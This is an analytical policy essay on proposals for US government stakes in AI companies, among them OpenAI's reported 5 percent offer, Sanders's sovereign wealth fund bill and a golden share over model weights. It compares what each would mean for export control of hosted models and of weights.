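Trump has given the fewest details. He is interested in voluntary stakes and approaches them as a dealmaker seeking a profit, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. On 5 June he spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a report that households might receive a dividend. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

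On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Under the proposal, other leading American laboratories would do the same, and the shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend (CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions that the shares could also go into Trump Accounts, which the government created for children's savings. It is unclear whether the shares would carry votes.

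OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the idea with Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick had lifted the controls on Anthropic's models two days before the report appeared. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent would be worth more than $40 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. The article also reports that the talks were still "conceptual" and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Microsoft and Meta have reportedly shown little interest in such ideas (eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*).

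Altman says OpenAI is offering the government a stake so that the public can share in the profits of AI. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), suggests other possible motives, such as winning Trump's friendship or government contracts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, thinks the AI labs may want insurance against regulation. If he is right, OpenAI is offering the shares partly to get the lenient regulation that critics of government ownership fear.

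The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would require every AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. Wu points out that the bill covers companies from AI developers to chipmakers. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

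A fund inside the Treasury, run by a seven-member commission, would hold the shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. One member would represent public safety or national security interests.

The commission would cast all the fund's votes and put as many directors as it could on each company's board. Those directors could put public safety above profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. In a speech archived on govinfo, Sanders said the fund's votes and "equal representation" on boards would let the government block decisions that hurt the public. That may understate the government's power, because other shareholders could never outvote a holder of exactly half the votes, and some of them would not vote. The bill has no clause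 on exports or model weights.

The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June, the last action BillTrack50 (2026) recorded. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. The Congressional Research Service also says companies might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

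| Proposal | Size | Holder | Rights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's remarks | Unclear | Undecided | None announced | No public details as of July 2026 |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% of each leading laboratory | A public fund like Alaska's, or perhaps Trump Accounts | Dividends, with votes unsettled | "Conceptual" talks in July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | A Treasury fund run by an independent commission | Full votes and board seats | In committee since June 2026 |

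Wu distinguishes between ownership that shares out AI's gains and ownership that strengthens public oversight. As reported, OpenAI's offer would only share out the gains, while Sanders wants ownership to do both.

Anthropic has not publicly offered shares. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake, but Anthropic declined to comment (The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*). The company does not object to public ownership in principle. The findings in Sanders's bill quote Anthropic's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth. Anthropic has also suggested a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI industry, which would give the public money without giving the government shares.

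David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until shortly before the June remarks and still advises the White House, has publicly warned against such stakes. Axios attributes his objection mostly to libertarian views and to concern about what Democrats might do with the shares. The second concern also applies to export control. Trump's officials might accept a passive stake and leave the company alone, while a later administration could use the same shares to press for a say over which countries may use the company's models. But even without the shares, that administration could send Anthropic another letter like the one of June 2026, so refusing them would remove only some of its leverage.

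### Why a model is unlike a tank or a chip

A government usually decides on a tank sale once, before delivery. RUAG's Leopard 1s sat in an Italian warehouse while the Swiss cabinet decided whether to allow their sale. Once a buyer has the tanks, the exporting country has to rely on promises about where they will go. AI chips are much the same, because they keep working for years in whatever data centre they end up in.

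Hosted access is easier to withdraw than exported goods. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos worldwide within hours of Lutnick's letter, and no foreign customer had the weights. The exporter also loses less than a shipbuilder would. When France refused to deliver the Mistrals to Russia, it had to deal with two nearly finished warships, whereas a laboratory that cuts off foreign users can use the same computers to serve domestic ones. But the laboratory cannot take back answers the model has already given, so someone who used it to find a security hole still knows where the hole is.

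Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and whoever has a copy can run the model indefinitely and try to strip out its safeguards. A government that approves the transfer of weights to a foreign company can later block the transfer of the next model, but it cannot recall the first.

An AI company's foreign customers pay every month, while a shipyard is paid once for a warship, apart from maintenance and spare parts. A shareholder would therefore value permission to serve a foreign market based on many years of expected subscription revenue.

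These differences give a government shareholder mixed incentives. It would want to guard the weights for security reasons and because a rival running a stolen copy would take away paying customers. Its financial and security interests conflict over hosted access, where each new foreign subscriber adds revenue and possibly risk. They can also conflict over weights when a foreign government offers a high price for a copy on its own servers.

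### What 5 percent of OpenAI would earn abroad

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune. The following example assumes that half of this revenue comes from abroad and that foreign sales earn a 30 percent profit margin, the rate used in the earlier example. Neither assumption comes from OpenAI.

Foreign sales would then be $25 billion a year and the profit on them $7.5 billion. After federal tax at 21 percent, $5.9 billion would remain, and a 5 percent holder's share of that would be about $296 million.

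The effect on the share price could be much larger. OpenAI's July valuation of $852 billion is about 17 times its current revenue. If investors value foreign and domestic revenue alike, half of that valuation, or $426 billion, depends on foreign customers. The government's 5 percent share of that half would be worth about $21 billion.

| What the government gets | From 18 days of foreign sales | From a year of foreign sales | In share value that depends on foreign sales |
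|---|---|---|---|
| Tax at 21%, once OpenAI is profitable | $78 million | $1.6 billion | none |
| 5% stake | $15 million | $296 million | $21 billion |
| 50% stake, as under Sanders's bill | $146 million | $3.0 billion | $213 billion |

The June controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days. A suspension of that length would cost a 5 percent holder about $15 million in lost profit, too little to influence the White House. A permanent ban on foreign users could cost it $21 billion on paper. So the stake would hardly discourage an emergency shutdown, but it would give officials a strong reason to keep the shutdown short and to resist a lasting rule. Investors might also take a brief shutdown as a warning of more to come, and if OpenAI's value fell by 5 percent as a result, the government's stake would lose about $2.1 billion.

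These estimates are rough. If only 30 percent of revenue comes from abroad, every figure in the table falls by 40 percent. The June controls covered only Anthropic's newest models, so some customers could have kept paying for older ones. The valuation is also several months older than the revenue figure.

In the table, the government receives more than five times as much a year from tax as from its 5 percent stake. But Mallaby says OpenAI is "certainly losing money", and a company with losses pays little or no corporate income tax. Past losses would also cut its tax bill for some years after it became profitable. Shares would therefore give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's foreign sales well before tax did.

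### Ownership as a way to control models

Supporters of public stakes mostly talk about money and democracy. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of the government's deals overlook their "civic dividends". Sanders comes closest to addressing the spread of AI models when he says that shareholder votes could block harmful decisions. Applied to exports, his argument depends on three claims about what an owner can do.

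A director appointed by the government would learn early what a company's models can do, since a laboratory often knows about a dangerous ability months before the public does. A 5 percent holder with no director would learn only what other shareholders learn. Even a full owner can miss a great deal: Norway owned all of Kongsberg and did not know that the company was selling forbidden controllers to the Soviet Union. The government also sees some models early without a seat on the board. Anthropic let officials test Fable before its release, and the weakness that led to the controls was reported by an Amazon researcher who had tested the model.

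The best argument for a government board seat is that a director might learn about activity that the government's review misses. The review is voluntary, as The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* notes, and it covers models on their way to release. A company might run a powerful model internally for a long time without submitting it, or negotiate with a foreign partner for months before applying for anything. But the government could get the same information if Congress required laboratories to report powerful models they use internally, and the reports could go directly to the licensing office.

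Supporters could also cite an owner's power to veto transfers of model weights, which depends on the terms of its shares. A 5 percent holder can't block anything the other shareholders want. A holder of half the votes can block whatever comes to a vote, but managers may treat a contract to run a model in a foreign data centre as ordinary business and never put it to the board. A veto also doesn't prevent theft of the weights.

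The government could use a golden share to require its consent before model weights leave the country, whoever in the company made the decision. Commerce already has fairly good authority over transfers of weights abroad, so the share would mainly add a veto over open release. American export rules generally exempt technology that a company has published, so a laboratory that posted its weights online for anyone to download might need no licence.

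Sanders's bill would make a veto awkward to use across the industry. It would forbid the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. If the commission told every laboratory to keep its weights out of the same country, a company could argue that this broke the rule. The rule is a sensible guard against collusion, which a single owner with directors on rival boards could easily arrange. But it could also stop the commission from holding all companies to the same limit, as a licensing authority routinely does.

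The remaining claim is that a government with a stake could cut off foreign users without stretching export law. Lutnick restricted foreign use of hosted models in June, but lawyers doubt that the law covers it. A company that cut off foreign users because the government had voted for it as an owner would avoid that question.

The government's authority to own the shares is also doubtful. Intel shareholders are already in court over it, and OpenAI's plan may need an act of Congress. A Congress willing to pass a law on shares could instead pass one specifying when hosted access needs a licence. A company can sign a contract in a week, while Congress has had a bill on remote access before it and not passed it. But a contract gives the public less protection than a licensing procedure does, as Lutnick's reported telephone call to US Steel showed.

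A stake also gives the government rights only in the companies whose shares it holds. If OpenAI gave up 5 percent and Meta refused, the government would have no shareholder rights over what Meta did with its weights. Sanders's bill would avoid that problem by making the transfer of shares compulsory, but it would lead to a legal fight that could last for years.

### The case against a stake

Axios warned in July that a stake in OpenAI would give the government "a vested interest" when it weighed whether to limit one of the company's models. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises the question of regulatory conflicts. The objection is that $296 million a year is trivial beside the federal budget and less than the tax the government would collect from a profitable OpenAI even without a stake. An owner also has reason to fear a catastrophe,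 because a cyberattack carried out with OpenAI's model could destroy the value of its stake.

Critics answer that politicians care less about the treasury's total than about who receives the money. A dividend would make millions of households notice when OpenAI's profits fell. That pressure could be strong under Sanders's plan. His summary of the act estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, since the fund would own only half of each. A commission that had to find that much could hardly ignore foreign customers. The bill does counter this pressure by directing the commission to promote public safety and financial solvency,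 with no mention of profit.

Critics also expect the government to favour a company it partly owns over that company's rivals. Commerce can send an "is informed" letter to one company without the formal agreement of other departments. If the government held shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic, it could restrict Anthropic and leave OpenAI alone, and even a justified restriction would look like an attack on a competitor. OpenAI proposes to address this by asking every leading laboratory to contribute the same percentage. A government that owned 5 percent of each would gain little by shifting customers between them.

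Equal stakes in the big laboratories would still leave the government with no stake in other AI companies. The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government shareholder would protect incumbents. In export policy, that could mean readily approving the big laboratories' hosted services while strictly limiting a start-up that wanted to publish its weights and would pay the fund nothing. Officials might have sound security reasons for that policy, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether money had influenced it.

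A government can favour a company without owning shares in it, though a stake would add a reason to do so. In early 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In an interview published on 19 June, a week after the export controls began, he said the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Anthropic's standing with the president changed within four months without any change in what the government owned.

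Third, critics worry that allies would hesitate to rely on American models if Washington owned part of the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union lost access to Mythos in June. If Washington held a stake, foreign governments may ask whether the next cut-off is meant to protect security or to extract a better price. Government ownership may also raise fears about access to users' data, as China's 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary has done for TikTok. Britain has already launched a £500 million fund, in 2026, to reduce its dependence on foreign AI.

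Government ownership might make Washington a more dependable supplier, because a shareholder loses money when the service stops. Foreign customers learned in June that a government with no shares in a company could shut down its best products overnight with little loss to itself. But the same financial interest would make Washington a less careful regulator. Allies who mainly fear being cut off might welcome the stake, while those who fear surveillance or political pressure would not. Both groups would probably be more reassured by published rules on when the government may suspend access, and for how long.

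### Three designs compared

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observes that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. For export control, the rights that come with a stake matter more than its size. The table compares a passive 5 percent stake, a golden share that covers only model weights, and a licensing law with no stake. The golden share would pay no dividend, but the company would need the government's consent to send weights abroad, store them on foreign servers, publish them or sell the business that held them.

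| | Passive 5% stake | Golden share limited to weights | Licensing law, no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials learn before release | What other shareholders learn | Plans that need their consent | Whatever the law makes companies report |
| Weights sent abroad | No control | Veto | Licence |
| Weights published for anyone | No control | Veto | Licence, if Congress covers publication |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | No control | No control | Licence, if Congress covers remote access |
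| Yearly gain from foreign sales in the OpenAI example, besides tax | $296 million | None | None |
| Companies covered | Those that agree | Those that agree | All |
| Protection for the company | The contract | The terms of the share | Reasons and appeal, if Congress requires them |

A passive stake is the worst of these options for control, because it gives the government money from foreign sales but no power over them. A passive stake in OpenAI could still be a sensible way to share wealth, but it should be held independently of the Commerce Department, perhaps by a fund with its own trustees. Anthropic's idea of a dividend paid from taxes would share wealth without the government owning shares.

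A golden share limited to model weights is a better design because it gives the state a veto over the one kind of export that nobody can reverse, and the state earns nothing by approving it. The veto might also survive a legal challenge better than a ban on publishing weights, because the company would have agreed to the veto in advance but could attack a ban as a limit on free speech. That advantage would disappear if a court found that officials had obtained the agreement by threatening the company's licences, and Intel's experience makes such a threat easy to imagine.

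US Steel's golden share requires the president's consent, so a similar veto over model weights would give a politician something to bargain with. The president could, for instance, approve a data centre abroad in return for a new one at home. Giving the veto to the security agencies, and requiring them to decide by a deadline and give written reasons, would make such trades harder, as would limiting the veto to decisions about weights.

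Only a licensing law would cover both hosted access and companies that never agreed to a stake. Congress could include a definition of the models covered, tests that apply to every developer, and a short emergency suspension that officials must justify to the other departments within days, all of which the June letter lacked. It could also order laboratories to report dangerous abilities in models they use only internally, which would address the best argument for a government director. Lawmakers would have to revise the definitions often, since a threshold based on computing power or test scores may be out of date within a year.

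A golden share would still be useful alongside such a law if Congress exempted published models, because it would cover open releases by the companies that had agreed to it. All other developers would remain free to publish.
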